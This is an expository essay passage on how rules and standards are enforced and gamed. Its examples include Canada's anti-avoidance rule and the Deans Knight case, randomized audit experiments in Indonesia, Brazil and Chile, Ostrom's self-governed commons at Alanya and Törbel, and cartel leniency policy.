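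Lawmakers often don't foresee tax schemes, because people design them after reading the rules. Many countries therefore have a general anti-avoidance rule, which lets the authorities cancel the tax benefit of an arrangement that follows the letter of the law but abuses its purpose. Despite its name, a general anti-avoidance rule is mostly a standard in Kaplow's sense.

Canada has had a general anti-avoidance rule since 1988. Canadian companies can set old losses against later profits, but they generally lose this right when somebody else takes control and starts a different business. In 2008 an investor signed an agreement with a company that had about C$90 million in unused losses and other deductions. The agreement gave the investor most of the benefits of control without a majority of the votes, and the company, later called Deans Knight, used the deductions to reduce the tax on income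 from a new business. Canada's Tax Court allowed this in 2019, but an appeal court reversed the decision in 2021. The Supreme Court agreed with the appeal court in 2023, seven to one.

In this case, the law let the government defeat a scheme that no specific rule covered, but it took 15 years to get an answer, and judges disagreed about it. The usual objection to such a law is that honest companies may avoid useful transactions because they can't tell what a court will say. Britain's version, introduced in 2013, applies only when nobody could reasonably regard an arrangement as a reasonable course of action. This protects more honest taxpayers but doesn't stop milder avoidance.

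General rules against tax avoidance may have reduced it in China and Britain, but it is hard to measure by how much because both countries made other tax changes around the same time. Sidney Leung and colleagues reported in 2019 that listed Chinese companies avoided less tax after China adopted a general rule in 2008. But the same law cut the main rate of company tax from 33 to 25 per cent, which also made avoidance less rewarding. The British tax authority's estimates of avoidance have fallen since 2013, but from 2014 the government also made many users of avoidance schemes pay the disputed tax up front.

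Standards give people new things to game. A company can collect documents that give a business reason for something it did to save tax. If the law requires reasonable precautions, a factory can exaggerate what they would cost. Officials can also misuse the discretion a standard gives them, and it is harder to show that they have broken a standard than a rule.

### Audits in Indonesia, Brazil and Chile

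Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, ran a randomized experiment on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. He compared engineers' estimates of what had gone into each road with what the village claimed to have spent. Like the air samples that exposed illegal CFC production, the estimates didn't depend on records kept by the people being checked.

In an experiment with village road projects in Indonesia, officials in about half of the villages learned beforehand that the government was certain to audit their project. Normally about 4 per cent of projects were audited. The share of spending that went missing fell from 27.7 to 19.2 per cent as a result, according to *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs such experiments. The villages put more materials into their roads, and the audits saved more than they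 cost, even though many people considered the audit agency itself corrupt.

Some of the misconduct shifted to hiring, as village elites gave more jobs to family members, which auditors found harder to detect. The villages still benefited because their roads contained more of what they had paid for, but counting only missing money would have overstated the improvement. Nearly a fifth of the spending still went missing even when an audit was certain, which is less surprising if officials thought an audit would not necessarily lead to punishment.

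Random audits can deter wrongdoing at a lower cost than auditing every project. From 2003, Brazil's government used a public lottery to choose which towns to audit. In 2018, Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan estimated that being audited reduced later corruption in a town by about 8 per cent, mainly because officials became more worried about legal action.

Inspecting more often can make enforcement less effective. Andrés González-Lira and Ahmed Mobarak studied market stalls in Chile that kept selling a species of hake during a seasonal ban. They randomly varied the inspections and sent undercover shoppers to see whether the fish was still for sale. Inspections worked less well when they followed a predictable schedule or were very frequent, because sellers learned how to get around them. Telling consumers about the ban was almost as cost-effective as inspecting stalls, and it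 did not give sellers a chance to learn how inspectors worked.

The time of an inspection has to stay secret only until the inspector arrives, but a formula is harder to keep secret because people can learn about it from every decision it produces. Björkegren and colleagues cite a press report of a fraudster who studied an African lender's decisions for months using 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in one day. A secret formula may outperform a published one for years and then fail suddenly. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works.

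### Rules made by the people they bind

A controller can sometimes leave much of the work of control to the people who must follow the rule. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom examined communities that had shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation water for decades or centuries without ruining them. Many economists had expected such resources to need either private owners or government control.

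At Alanya, in Turkey, about a hundred fishers had fought over the best places to set their nets. In the 1970s they worked out a system by trial and error. Each September they drew lots for the fishing sites, and each day everyone moved one site along, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. The fishers needed no inspectors, because anyone who took a good site out of turn was likely to meet the fisher whose turn it was, who would lose by it.

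In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let people send only as many cows to the shared summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. Feeding a cow all winter takes hay, so the number was hard to fake. The official who fined offenders kept half of each fine, which gave him a reason to keep checking.

Ostrom also listed features that long-lasting arrangements tended to share. These arrangements set clear limits on who could use the resource and gave most users a say in changing the rules. The people who checked whether the rules were followed were users or answered to them, and a first offence usually brought only a small penalty. Rules like these may also provoke less of the distrust seen in the laboratory experiments on control.

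This evidence comes mostly from case studies, so it can't show that self-made rules caused the success. People who already trust one another may find it easier both to write rules and to keep them. Later comparisons of irrigation systems in Nepal gave somewhat stronger evidence. Systems run by farmers tended to get more water to the fields furthest from the source than systems run by government agencies, often with simpler equipment. But farmers may have taken charge mainly where the job was easier.

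Governments can't get the same result just by inviting people to meetings. Olken also tested this in Indonesia by encouraging more villagers to attend the meetings where officials accounted for the spending. The working-paper version of *Monitoring Corruption* reports that this reduced missing wages but not missing materials. Villagers may have had less reason to complain about missing gravel, which harmed each road user only slightly, than about missing wages, which were their own money.

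In another paper called *Monitoring Corruption*, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) re-examined the experiment and found that participation substantially reduced missing spending in villages without an audit, but not in villages with one. They argued that people take less part in monitoring when an effective authority is already doing it. A government that adds audits to a community's own checks may therefore gain less than it expects.

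Rules that people make for themselves can also break down when newcomers arrive. Ostrom described a fishery at Bodrum, further west along the Turkish coast, that had once done well. Then larger boats moved in, and other people began catching fish for the tourist trade. The groups had little in common and no effective way to agree on limits, and catches became less profitable for everyone. A website with millions of anonymous users has a similar problem, since someone it bans can return under another name.

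Trust may also help the wrong people. Companies that secretly fix prices also write their own rules, watch one another and punish members who sell too much. The authorities want to break the trust among these companies, so since 1993 the United States has promised not to criminally prosecute the first one that confesses, provided it meets certain conditions. Every member then has to worry that another will confess first.
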